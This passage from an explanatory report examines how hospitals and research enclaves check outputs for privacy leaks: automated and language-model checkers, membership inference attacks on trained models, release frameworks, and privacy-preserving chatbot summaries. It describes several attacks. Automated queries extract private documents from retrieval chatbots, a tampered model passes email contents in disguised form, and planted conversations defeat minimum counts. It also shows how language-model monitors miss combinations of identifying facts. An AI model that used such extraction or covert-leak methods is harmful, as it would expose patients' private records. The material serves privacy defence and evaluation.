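0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 509 answers

Only nine or ten of these would be leaks, so staff would have to read more than 50 answers to find each one. The nine checkers in the earlier estimate could together read 200 a day. To stay within that limit and still catch 95% of the leaks, the model could wrongly flag at most 1.9% of harmless answers.

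The hospital can measure both rates beforehand with the same kind of invented patients that it uses to test its human reviewers. With 400 planted leaks, staff could estimate the share the model catches to within about two percentage points. They would have to repeat the test after every change of model or prompt. The planted leaks should include indirect ones, such as a village and a week of admission, because a model may be good at spotting names but poor at spotting other identifying details.

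Some designs also let a model rewrite what it flags. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a module that monitors another model's output and paraphrases anything that appears to contain sensitive information. Paraphrasing removes wording that someone might recognise, but "a patient from the village was treated for alcohol withdrawal" is no safer when paraphrased as "a villager received help with a drinking problem", so a paraphrased answer needs the same check as a new one.

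### When checkers lean on the software

Members of the public who discussed SACRO's plans wanted checkers to be trained to concentrate just as hard when the software's report is green. That is hard with any automatic reviewer whose green results almost always turn out to be right. The viewer also slightly discourages checkers from disagreeing with the software, because they have to write a comment when they do.

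The effect could outweigh the benefits of automation. Suppose an enclave for business data receives 100 disclosive files. Of these, 60 have a small count, 10 have a dominant contributor, and 30 have a problem that ACRO doesn't test for, such as differencing. An attentive person never tests for dominance and misses one in ten of the other problems, while ACRO catches all the small counts and dominant contributors.

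| Who checks | Small counts missed | Dominance missed | Others missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people working independently | 0.6 | 10 | 0.3 | About 11 |
| ACRO and one attentive person | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ACRO and one person who relaxes at a green report and misses half of the rest | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why an enclave should hesitate before it replaces a second checker with software. The replacement is safe only if the remaining checker keeps looking for what the software can't test. The viewer could help by listing next to each green result what ACRO has not examined, such as earlier releases. Checkers could also record their own verdict before seeing the software's on, say, one file in ten. The enclave could then compare how often they disagree with the software when they don't know its verdict and when they do.

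### Dividing the work

SATRE's *Output Management*, part of a reference design for British enclaves, treats automatic checking as support for a human output checker. This leaves open which tasks to automate, and evidence from ACRO and ReLEAF suggests dividing them between software and people by the kind of question involved.

| Checker | Tasks | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Exact software | Counting contributors, testing dominance, finding zeros, comparing a request with the approved file types, searching for names and patient numbers | Can block a release |
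| Language model | Finding missing explanations, spotting indirect descriptions of a person in text, suggesting which sentences a reviewer should read first | Can flag or query, but can't clear what the software has blocked |
| Person | Exceptions, zeros that depend on a law or a local rule, whether neighbours or colleagues would recognise someone, disagreements between the other two | Decides |

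Exact software should do every check that can be stated as a rule, including some checks on text, because it gives the same answer every time and staff can inspect its settings. UK TRE Community's *Streamlining manual output checking* reports that participants in a 2023 workshop mentioned financial firms that had successfully used a commercial search service to look for personal identifiers. Trained models need their own tests, and *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a companion package, SACRO-ML, that provides them.

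A language model's warnings are more useful than its approvals. If it wrongly flags a harmless report, a person loses a few minutes, but if it wrongly approves one, it may expose a patient's information. The hospital can therefore use the model to add warnings to tables, reports and agents' files, and still have a person read all of them.

This arrangement doesn't work for a chatbot's answers, because nobody reads the ones that the model doesn't flag. The model's result is final for some 9,800 of the 10,000 answers a day, though the hospital may call the model an adviser. Even if it catches 95% of the leaks, one gets out every two days. The hospital should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable, and if it isn't, restrict what the chatbot can read instead of adding another reviewer.

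## Releasing a model trained on sensitive data

The hospital can switch off a chatbot that starts to leak, but it can't switch off a model it has exported, because anyone who has the file can copy it and test it for years. The data scientists who want to take their readmission model out of the enclave are therefore asking for an irreversible decision about a file that nobody can check by reading it.

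### What a checker can't see

Output checkers treat regressions as safe because one more record changes all the numbers at once. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, by Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues, explains why trained models are not comparable, though they look similar at first. A very large statistical model might have a hundred coefficients, while a machine-learning model may have millions of parameters. Statisticians also mostly want to know about general patterns, such as whether tall people are better at basketball. Someone building a predictive model wants to know how good a particular person will be, so keeping individual detail helps the model.

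Some models store training records outright. A nearest-neighbour model predicts what will happen to a patient by finding the most similar past patients, so the file has to contain their records. Support vector machines, another common type, also keep some of their training records. Ritchie and colleagues give an example of a tiny model file that contains all of its training data.

Other models store no records but can still memorise them. During training, software feeds the model a record, measures the error in its prediction, and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the error smaller. When thousands of records are similar, they push the weights the same way and the model learns a general pattern. If only one patient has a certain combination of illnesses, the adjustments fit that patient alone. A model with enough weights, trained on the same record several times,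 can fit that patient almost exactly. A language model trained on the letters could memorise wording in the same way. Someone who typed the first half of a sentence from a letter might then get the real diagnosis as the second half, which researchers call extraction.

It's also unclear how exact a copy has to be before it counts as disclosure. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the staff who treated an unusual tumour might recognise it from an imperfect reconstruction of the scan.

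### Guessing who was in the training data

In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trained the model on its addiction patients, a correct guess reveals a diagnosis, but for the readmission model it reveals only that the person was in hospital.

The best-known strong method is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. Suppose the attacker already knows most of a patient's record, including that he was readmitted.

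1. The attacker collects similar records and trains many "reference models" on them, half with the patient's record and half without it.
2. She asks each reference model how likely the patient was to be readmitted. The models that had his record might say about 90%, and the others about 60%.
3. She asks the hospital's model the same question. If the answer is 88%, his record was probably in the training data.

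Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true positive rate is the share of people in the training data whom the attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags. Researchers usually test attacks on equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes the attacks look more effective than they are. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) recalculates published results for the case where one person in ten is a member. The table applies the rates of three attacks from that review, all on image collections, to a region of a million people, of whom 100,000 are in the hospital's data.

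| True positive rate | False positive rate | Patients correctly flagged | Others wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.06% | 99,000 | 27,540 | 78% |
| 7.3% | 0.1% | 7,300 | 900 | 89% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 2,200 | 9 | 99.6% |

If there were equal numbers of members and non-members, 97% of the first attack's flags would be correct. In the region, more than one in five of its flags are wrong, so anyone it flags can plausibly deny having been a patient. The third attack should worry a checker most because it identifies 2,200 patients almost with certainty, even though it misses nearly all the others. For this reason, recent studies report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags almost no non-members.

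### Old rules applied to models

Running such an attack takes a lot of computing, so Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, looked to the rules that checkers already use for warning signs that take less computing to find. They studied models built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 80 and how often she has been admitted before, until each patient reaches an end point, or leaf, which holds a prediction. The leaves divide the patients into groups, as the cells of a table do.

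| Rule for tables and regressions | Equivalent test on a model | For 100,000 patients and a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Enough people in every cell | Enough training records in every leaf or, for other types of model, enough records that get the same output | No leaf may rest on fewer than 10 patients |
| No group in which everyone, or no one, has the trait | No predicted probability below the threshold divided by the number of training records | No patient's predicted chance of readmission may be below 0.01% or above 99.99% |
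| At least 10 more observations than estimated quantities | At least 10 more training records than adjustable values in the model | At most 99,990 adjustable values |

The rules don't transfer perfectly. Ritchie and colleagues note that a tree may have many leaves in which everybody had the same outcome, each differing slightly from the next, and nobody has settled whether any one of these leaves matters. The last rule would reject any language model trained only on the hospital's letters, because such models have millions or billions of weights, so it can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one.

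Preen and Smith tested three types of tree-based model on six datasets, most of them medical. One had records of 1,776 intensive care patients and another of 583 people tested for liver disease. They varied training settings, such as maximum tree depth, which gave about 73,600 combinations of dataset, model type and settings. For each combination, they trained models on ten random splits of the data and attacked them with LiRA, using 100 reference models.

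They first asked whether the settings alone could predict which models would be most at risk. From the intensive care data they derived short rules to identify the riskiest fifth of settings. One rule flags settings that let a tree grow more than seven levels deep, have leaves of seven or fewer records, and split groups of 15 or fewer. On the other five datasets, the rules classified 91% to 95% of settings correctly on average, depending on the type of model. Those figures overstate how well the rules worked, because calling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time. But the rules did find 78% to 98% of the riskiest settings without anybody training a model.

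Avoiding those settings reduced accuracy only slightly. In one case, accuracy fell by 0.005 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the attack's success fell by 0.13 on the same scale.

Preen and Smith then applied the tests in the table to the finished models. Nearly every model that failed all of them was vulnerable to LiRA to some degree, but many that passed were vulnerable too. Failing the tests can therefore justify refusing to release a model, but passing them is not enough to justify releasing it.

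LiRA itself found significantly more members than random guessing in only 451 of the 73,600 cases at one low false positive rate, and in only 97 at a stricter rate. Its most confident guesses were still nearly always better than its least confident ones, so the attack had usually detected some sign of membership, but not enough to identify individuals reliably. Small datasets may partly explain this. At least four of the six had 5,000 records or fewer, and with only a few hundred non-members, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows less than one false positive.

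### From GRAIMATTER to RELEASE-AI

British enclaves began working on common rules for models in 2022 with a project called GRAIMATTER. Its final report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), concluded that nobody can tell whether a model is disclosive by looking at it. It advised enclaves to simulate attacks before release, withhold some data from the researchers, and charge for the extra work. The simulated attacks need the withheld data to compare people in the training data with otherwise similar people outside it. If the two groups differ in other ways, an attack may succeed just by detecting those differences.

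The project's software grew into SACRO-ML, which Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*. Before training, it warns a researcher if her settings break limits that the enclave keeps in a file she can't edit. The warning is useful because the usual decision-tree software lets a leaf hold a single record by default. If she later changes the settings without retraining, to make the model look safer, the package detects the change and runs attacks on the model.

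After training, SACRO-ML runs LiRA and two "worst-case" attacks, which give the attacker more knowledge than any outsider would have. This is meant to leave a margin for attacks invented after release, which enclaves can't foresee. The first worst-case attack tries to tell whether a person's record was in the training data. The second removes one item from a patient's record, such as whether he smokes, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident. Its success rate on patients in the training data is then divided by its success rate on other patients. If it fills in smoking correctly for 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, the ratio is 1.5. Any useful model helps people guess, so only a ratio above 1 suggests that the model has leaked something about the patients it was trained on. Staff receive the results in a readable report.

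*How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest framework, RELEASE-AI. It has 28 statements in six phases, from the design of a project to the release of the model. Each statement assigns a task to someone, such as the researcher or the enclave's staff, and specifies whether they must, should or could do it. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A readmission model that goes to one partner hospital under contract would presumably rank low on both, while a model trained on addiction patients and posted online would rank high.

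An earlier poster, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), shows how this could save work. It groups models by the kind of output they produce, as the statbarns do for statistics, so staff and researchers only have to agree which group a model belongs to. If models in that group store training records, staff and researchers either anonymise the training data or let trusted users query the model without receiving it. Models in other groups need to be tested with simulated attacks.

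Many of the same people worked on all of these, including Smith, whose university leads SACRO's development. Enclaves elsewhere have their own procedures, but nobody has published a comparison of how many leaks each procedure catches.

### Language models

Attacks on language models are harder to study because LiRA requires many reference models, and training even one large language model is very expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to find out how well a strong attack can do. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion weights, and the largest training sets held 50 million documents.

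Hayes and colleagues scored the attack by how often it ranked a randomly chosen training document above a randomly chosen document that was not in the training data, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Against models trained in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the attack scored from 0.55 to 0.70. Larger models weren't consistently more vulnerable. But when they trained one model on half as many documents, twice each, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.74. Documents processed late in training also tended to be at greater risk.

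These results are only partly reassuring for the hospital. It would fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised collection, rather than train one from scratch on 50 million documents. The 100,000 letters would come last in training, and developers often go through such a collection several times. Both conditions raised the risk in the experiments.

*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites an earlier experiment in which an attack on a fine-tuned model identified 18.9% of the training records at a false positive rate of 1%. The attack used a reference model trained on data from the same source. When the reference model was trained on similar data from elsewhere, the attack identified only 4.9%. In the region of a million people, the stronger attack would correctly flag 18,900 patients and wrongly flag 9,000 other people, so about two flags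 in three would be right.

Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between the documents that membership inference detects and those that can be extracted as text. A hospital would therefore have to test for both membership inference and extraction.

Enclaves are still developing such tests. DARE UK's *TransPECT* describes a 12-month project, led by the University of Edinburgh, on language models trained on clinical notes and administrative records. The team will work with DataLoch, an enclave in south-east Scotland, to extend SACRO-ML to these models and compare large models with lighter ones. It will also test two remedies: training with differential privacy, and unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence after training.

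### Do the attacks exaggerate the danger?

Jebreel and colleagues think membership inference is a weak threat and that relying on it makes people sacrifice accuracy needlessly. They reviewed 13 well-known attacks, mostly on image classifiers, and asked whether each worked on a model someone might really deploy, with few false positives and a reasonable amount of computation.

No attack met all of the conditions. Only 16 of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset gave reliable results when one person in ten was in the training data. In 27 of the 37 cases with enough information to judge, the target model was overfitted, meaning it did much better on its training records than on new ones. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of resources.

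Jebreel and colleagues also argue on logical grounds that if the training data cover only part of a population, the attacker can't be sure that a matching record belongs to the person she has in mind, and if the data cover everybody, as a census does, membership is no secret. The second point doesn't hold for a clinic, because a model may be trained on every patient the clinic has ever treated and outsiders still won't know who those patients are. Jebreel and colleagues accept that revealing membership of such a dataset can breach privacy.

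Their point about the computation an attack requires also depends on the type of model. Most attackers can't train dozens of copies of a large neural network, but tree-based models take little computation to train, and Preen and Smith used 100 reference models in each of their attacks.

Two other studies support part of the criticism. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds that ordinary precautions against overfitting remove much of LiRA's advantage without reducing the model's accuracy. It recommends using the attack to rank records by exposure rather than to identify members in a single run. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers exaggerate the vulnerability when they follow the usual practice of drawing all the training sets for their reference models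 from one fixed pool of records.

Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* cites an experiment in which an attack found 4% of the records overall, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but found the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. In the paper's own experiment, at the Swedish institute RISE, the same attack found 12.9% of the training records with 64 reference models and as few as 2.7% with eight. A hospital that used only eight to save computing could therefore have judged the same model almost five times safer.

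A carefully trained model probably poses little risk to the average patient, but it may badly expose a few unusual patients. People who consider the risk small and people who consider it serious can therefore both be right, as in the dispute over the census.

### What a pass means

A test may find nothing because the model is safe or because the test is weak. The RISE researchers show how to work out how much a test could have found. Suppose it wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, and the hospital runs it on 1,000 training records. Even if the model leaks nothing, the test will flag about one record. Three or more flags would occur by chance 8% of the time, and four or more 1.9% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard only four or more count as evidence of a leak.

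About seven of the 1,000 records would have to be leaking for a 95% chance of four flags, if the attack catches every leak. If it catches half, about 13 would have to leak, and if it catches one in ten, about 68. With fewer leaks, the model could well pass.

Testing more records helps only to a limited extent. Even with all 100,000 of the hospital's letters and a perfect attack, the limit is about 36 patients, and it rises to about 370 if the attack catches one leaking record in ten. Under European data protection guidelines published for consultation in July 2026, the likelihood of re-identification should be insignificant for every individual. No test of this size can show that.

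Nobody knows in advance what share of leaking records an attack will catch. The hospital can estimate it by planting "canaries" in the training data, which here would be letters about invented patients with very unusual histories. If the attack can't find the canaries in the finished model, its failure to find real patients is little evidence that their records are safe. If it finds nearly all the canaries but no real patients, that is much stronger evidence, provided that any real patients whose records leak resemble the invented ones. The hospital should plant only a few canaries so that they don't affect the model's predictions.

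A pass also applies only to the attacks that somebody ran, on that model and those data. A stronger attack may appear next year, and by then the enclave may have deleted the training data it would need to repeat the test when a patient asks whether the model exposes her. Removing exposed patients doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The RISE researchers describe an experiment in which a team removed the most exposed tenth of the records and trained new models on the rest. Records that had been safe became exposed, because they now belonged to the most unusual patients in the data.

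Data owners may expect more from simulated attacks than these tests can give. *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, by Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues, reports workshops in which data owners felt that such attacks gave adequate assurance for releasing a model. A report to data owners should state how many exposed patients the test could have missed. Someone other than the person who wants the release should run the test.

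### Handing over the model or answering questions

GRAIMATTER distinguished controls on the model from controls on queries. Controls on the model include safer settings, training with differential privacy and test attacks, all of which must be done before the model file leaves the enclave. With controls on queries, the model stays on the enclave's computers, and approved users send it queries and receive predictions.

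Hotchkiss and colleagues, who work with Dementias Platform UK, a research enclave, prefer the second approach. They identify three reasons for exporting a model but think none normally requires it. A researcher who wants others to check her work can let them apply for access inside the enclave. If she needs more training data, she can connect to other secure environments. If she wants doctors to use the model, the enclave can host it and return predictions.

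Keeping a model's weights private gives limited protection against membership inference, because the best attacks use only the model's predictions. It helps more against other attacks, such as one cited by the RISE researchers in which a team rebuilt a significant part of the training data from a model's parameters. The main advantage of hosting is that the enclave can still limit the number of queries, return "high risk" or "low risk" instead of an exact probability, and withdraw the model if a new attack appears.

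None of these limits fully prevents attacks. An attacker who sees only labels can still succeed by sending more queries, and she can spread them over many accounts. One AI company reported that people trying to copy its models had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. GRAIMATTER recommended that an outside party test any limits on queries. A hospital that hosts its model for a few named partners can enforce limits much more easily because it knows who holds each account.

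Hosting the model instead of releasing it as a file also means the host has to keep the service running for as long as doctors depend on it, and the partner hospital has to send the host details of its own patients.

### What enclaves allow now

Some enclaves have decided that releasing trained models is too risky. In December 2025, UK LLC, the service that links long-running British studies, let researchers apply to bring models in but barred them from taking any out, because the weights might contain information about participants (UK LLC, 2025). Since 21 May 2026, it has barred imports as well (UK LLC, 2026). Researchers may still use AI methods inside the enclave, but the import ban practically rules out language models, since few research projects could train a useful one from the records in a single enclave. UK LLC expects to relax its rules on imports as people come to understand the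 risks better.

Some organisations decide case by case whether to release a model. Findata, the Finnish authority for research use of health and social data, asks applicants 28 questions about the model, its training data and its intended use. Only one is about whether the model has been tested against attacks. Findata staff then assess the risk. Dementias Platform UK also assesses models before release and has built a hosting service (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025, *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*). The EU's law on health data requires the bodies that give researchers access to review downloads so that no personal data leave. Regulators and lawyers still disagree about whether a particular model counts as personal data.

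The hospital might avoid much of this difficulty by exporting a simpler model. Inside the enclave, a general-purpose language model not trained on the letters could answer a dozen fixed questions about each patient, and the data scientists would then fit an ordinary regression that predicts readmission from the answers. The hospital would export only the questions and about a dozen coefficients, which checkers already know how to review. The partner hospital could use the same questions on its own letters. The predictions would probably be somewhat less accurate than those of a model trained on the full text, but the data scientists can measure the difference inside the enclave before anyone decides whether the larger model is worth the risk.

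## Reviewing answers and reports a model writes from sensitive records

Checkers know how to review a dozen regression coefficients, but enclaves give them few guidelines for text, such as an answer or a report the hospital wants to release. Green and colleagues say that interviews and similar material should in theory go through the same process as statistics. The most useful examples come from companies and researchers outside enclaves who publish findings about people's web searches and conversations with chatbots. Those searches and conversations are also private text, and several teams have tested how well the methods for protecting them work.

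### What makes a sentence identifying

The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges Google to share anonymised search records. The European Commission proposed holding back long searches because they are more likely to contain personal details. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) objects that many people may type the same long search, and that the danger comes from searches only one person has made. The same is true of medical text. "Had a hip replacement in the spring and is still waiting for physiotherapy" fits hundreds of patients, while the much shorter "the vicar's overdose" identifies one man.

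A reviewer therefore has to ask how many people a sentence could describe. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a five-point scale for this, published in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The hospital examples here are invented.

| Score | Whom the text could point to | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person or a very small group | The vicar was treated for an overdose |
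| 2 | A particular small community or organisation | Staff at the village school have had panic attacks |
| 3 | A few thousand people | A patient from the town asked about dialysis |
| 4 | Somebody, but only with a lot of extra information | A patient who works nights slept badly after surgery |
| 5 | Nobody in particular | Patients asked for clearer discharge instructions |

Anthropic accepts scores of 3 and above. A hospital might want a stricter limit for some subjects. Anthropic says in a later privacy document, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), that narrowing a group to 20 identifiable people is much less serious if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship.

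Scores are opinions, and a hospital can check them by asking someone to try to identify people. Britain's data protection regulator calls this person a "motivated intruder", someone competent who can use any public source but has no inside access. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) reports such a test on search records prepared for the EU rules. In Mannheim, 19 of 29 submissions contained a correct identification. In nine other regions, the share ranged from 21% to 60%. The testers identified fewer than 2% of the 1,036 people they targeted in Mannheim, but they were right about most of those they named. A hospital that looked only at the average risk across all patients would miss this kind of risk.

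### How a question can bring out a letter

A chatbot that searches letters usually works in two stages. Software picks the passages closest in meaning to the question, then a language model receives the question and those passages and writes a reply. *External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an attack succeeds only if the software fetches a letter and the model then repeats it. The paper also counts near-copies as leaks, since ignoring them would understate the danger.

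Attackers can automate this. *ALDEN* (2026) describes a program that works out which questions are likely to bring up passages it hasn't yet seen, and it outperformed earlier attacks on several collections and models. Its targets had no defences or content filters, so the result applies to systems connected to private records without further protection. The attack was also slow and needed a dedicated graphics processor to produce each question.

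A passage can also contain far more than the question calls for. In an example from *RAGLeak* (2026), a user asks for the dates of a golf tournament, which the software finds in an email that also contains a street address, several email addresses and phone numbers. An ordinary model replies with only the dates. But a model that somebody had tampered with before it was installed passed on most of the email in a disguised form that the attacker could decode. The same attack worked on medical text.

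Neither a reviewer reading the tampered reply nor software that searches for phone numbers would find one in it, so the hospital needs protection before the model starts writing. It can limit the search to letters the user is already allowed to read, which removes most of what anyone could gain from a trick. It can also have software cut each passage down to the part relevant to the question, and use only models whose origin it can verify.

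### Describing groups instead of people

For a report on many records, the model that writes the text need not see the records at all. Anthropic built Clio on roughly this principle to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. As Tamkin and colleagues describe it, Clio works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it in a sentence or two, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and other proper nouns.
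2. Software groups the answers that are similar in meaning.
3. The software deletes any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads about 50 answers from each remaining group, and some from neighbouring groups for contrast. It writes a short title and a two-sentence description.
5. Another model scores each description on the five-point scale and removes those that score 1 or 2.

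Counting accounts as well as conversations handles cases like that of the man who wrote nine letters about one stay. The method is also cheap. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations in 2024.

Tamkin and colleagues measured privacy at three points, using 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries after the first step. No group description scored below 4. A language model assigned the scores, so these figures are only as reliable as its judgement. The researchers tested that model on 1,237 descriptions, about half of which they had planted with invented private details, and it classified 98% correctly. A planted name or address is easier to notice than a combination of ordinary facts that fits one person.

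Anthropic has since published increasingly detailed results from Clio. The first, in February 2025, drew on about a million conversations over seven days, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* covered more than 150 countries and every US state, and the January 2026 edition counted more than 3,000 work tasks. More detail makes minimum counts harder to meet. A million conversations split by 3,000 tasks and 150 countries would average about two in each of 450,000 cells. Anthropic withholds any group, or any overlap between groups, that has too few users.

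Other companies restrict the text further. In its review of such systems, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how OpenAI removes personal details from conversations, has models sort them into fixed categories, and publishes only results that combine at least 100 users. No model writes a free description, so no sentence could contain a private detail. A hospital could do this with complaints if a list of subjects chosen in advance were enough.

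### Outside researchers and outside testers

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR, put their own questions to the tool, by then called Anthropic Insights. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations. The teams never saw a conversation, and Anthropic's staff read every group description before passing it on. The staff altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Some of those groups described ways around Anthropic's safeguards, so the percentages don't measure only privacy problems.

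The arrangement resembles an enclave and had similar difficulties. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Anthropic's own researchers refine a question many times over several weeks, but a privacy review after every attempt would have made the outside studies impossible, so the outside teams practised on public conversations instead. Some questions that worked on those conversations produced misleading categories on the real data, much as students' findings from synthetic school records often failed to hold in the real ones.

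The wording of a question also affects accuracy. If a model is asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault in every one. Anthropic advises offering an answer such as "nothing notable". A hospital that asks a model what each patient complained about would need the same option, or its published counts would include complaints that nobody made.

Anthropic then gave the group descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 of computing credit to try to identify somebody. They identified no one, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum counts substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat such phrases. A hospital would have the same problem if a summary repeated the name of a small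 support group or the slogan of one clinic.

### When the attacker supplies the rest of the group

The Imperial team worked only from published results. Annamalai and colleagues also let their attacker add conversations to the collection. They tested their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They added an invented conversation, in which somebody described an illness, to 1,000 public ones. The attacker knew that person's age, sex and one symptom, and tried to find out the illness. The team repeated the test for 100 invented people.

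A strong language model that saw only the three known facts guessed the illness 22% of the time. With descriptions from a copy of Clio that ran on Claude models, the attacker was right 34% or 39% of the time, depending on the method. With another family of models, the attacker's accuracy reached 81%. The attack worked because the attacker's own conversations filled the target's group, so it met the minimum count even though the target was the only other person in it.

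The attacker could also choose to make a claim only when a description seemed to reveal the answer. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms, such claims were right every time with Claude models, but they became rarer as the collection grew:

| Conversations in the collection | Share of targets whose illness the attacker could name |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

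Across four families of models, the attacker extracted an illness from 163 groups. The model that scores descriptions rejected none of them and gave more than half the top score. Its reasoning was often that the text contained no names, that age and sex were common facts, and that the illness was a general one, but together those facts described one person. The 98% accuracy figure did not measure this kind of error.

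Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth it, because it reveals the sampling period only after a study and the planted conversations would have to be randomly selected from a very large volume. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn the details of a study in advance, and that criminals already run large numbers of automated accounts. For Claude's ordinary users, Anthropic's argument seems stronger, since the attack already failed 98% of the time at 100,000 conversations.

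The hospital's thousand complaints are the smallest collection in the table, so size gives it less protection, and anybody can write a complaint. But the hospital can identify its patients, which a chatbot company usually can't do with its users. If the hospital counts verified patients instead of letters or online accounts, someone who sends 49 complaints counts only once.

### Quotations defeat a minimum count

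Reports on complaints often include quotations, and a minimum count does little to make those quotations safe. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other unique strings in 3,000 artificial conversations, sorted the conversations into groups and published a summary of each group. When the summaries quoted typical conversations, they leaked at least one planted string from 50 of the 52 groups that contained any.

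Mehta then added two protections. Only groups of at least 25 conversations could appear, and software deleted anything that looked like an email address, a phone number or a planted string. The leaks fell to zero, and the number of published groups fell from 54 to 32. Mehta didn't test the protections separately, but we can roughly estimate what the size limit would have done alone. All 32 remaining groups contained planted strings. If the groups were the same as before, at most two of the 32 had not leaked earlier, so at least 30 would still have leaked without the deletion software.

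The software also searched for planted strings whose form was known in advance. It would have missed a description such as "the only midwife on the island", as Mehta acknowledges in general terms. A hospital that wants quotations should ask the patients for permission, or have the model invent an example and label it as invented.

### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does similar work under differential privacy. The system groups conversations with a method that adds noise, adds more noise to the size of each group, and drops groups that then fall below a minimum. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords.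 A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone.

A rare detail is very unlikely to appear in the summary, because it would have to be on the list and also common in the group. This also makes the summaries vaguer. When one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the ordinary method filed this under Russian language support, but Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

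Stricter privacy made this worse. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Adding up the privacy losses of all the steps gives these totals:

| Total privacy loss (ε) | Share of topics that survived |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even an ε of 5 is a weak guarantee in theory, since it would allow somebody who was 50% sure that a conversation was in the data to become 99% sure. Far less leaked in a test by Liu and colleagues, who hid one sensitive conversation among 99 others in half of 200 runs and tried to tell from the summaries which runs contained it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.53 against Urania, with an ε of 21, and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. The conversations were ordinary ones, so this was an easy test for both systems.

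Annamalai and colleagues made the attack harder by adding noise. With an ε of 25, their attacker's confident claims were right 48% of the time on Claude models, compared with every time against Clio. With an ε of 50, they were right 65% of the time on Claude models and every time on one other model family. Noise therefore gave protection at some settings that theorists would call inadequate, but not at every setting.

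Google has used Urania to study how people create images, and *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) says that private details among the keywords will not reach the summaries. This overstates the guarantee, which only limits how likely a leak is, by an amount that depends on the privacy parameter ε. Urania also protects individual conversations rather than people. *SHIP* (2026) compares several alternatives and notes that most handle one characteristic at a time. Those methods could count complaints by subject and patients by age, but could not show which subjects older patients complain about.

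### Fourteen patients, then thirteen

None of these systems compares a figure with every earlier figure, and that comparison matters most for a chatbot. Suppose a clinic has 600 patients, only one of whom is aged 90 or over. Its assistant answers questions from staff across the hospital group, most of whom aren't allowed to read the clinic's letters. A receptionist asks how many patients have hepatitis C, and the assistant says 14. A colleague asks how many patients under 90 have it, and the assistant says 13. Anyone who sees both answers and knows that a 93-year-old neighbour attends the clinic can infer that she has hepatitis C.

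| Check | "14 patients" | "13 patients under 90" |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10 | Passes | Passes |
| Class disclosure | Passes: 586 patients don't have it | Passes: 586 patients don't have it |
| Dominance | Passes: each patient counts once | Passes: each patient counts once |
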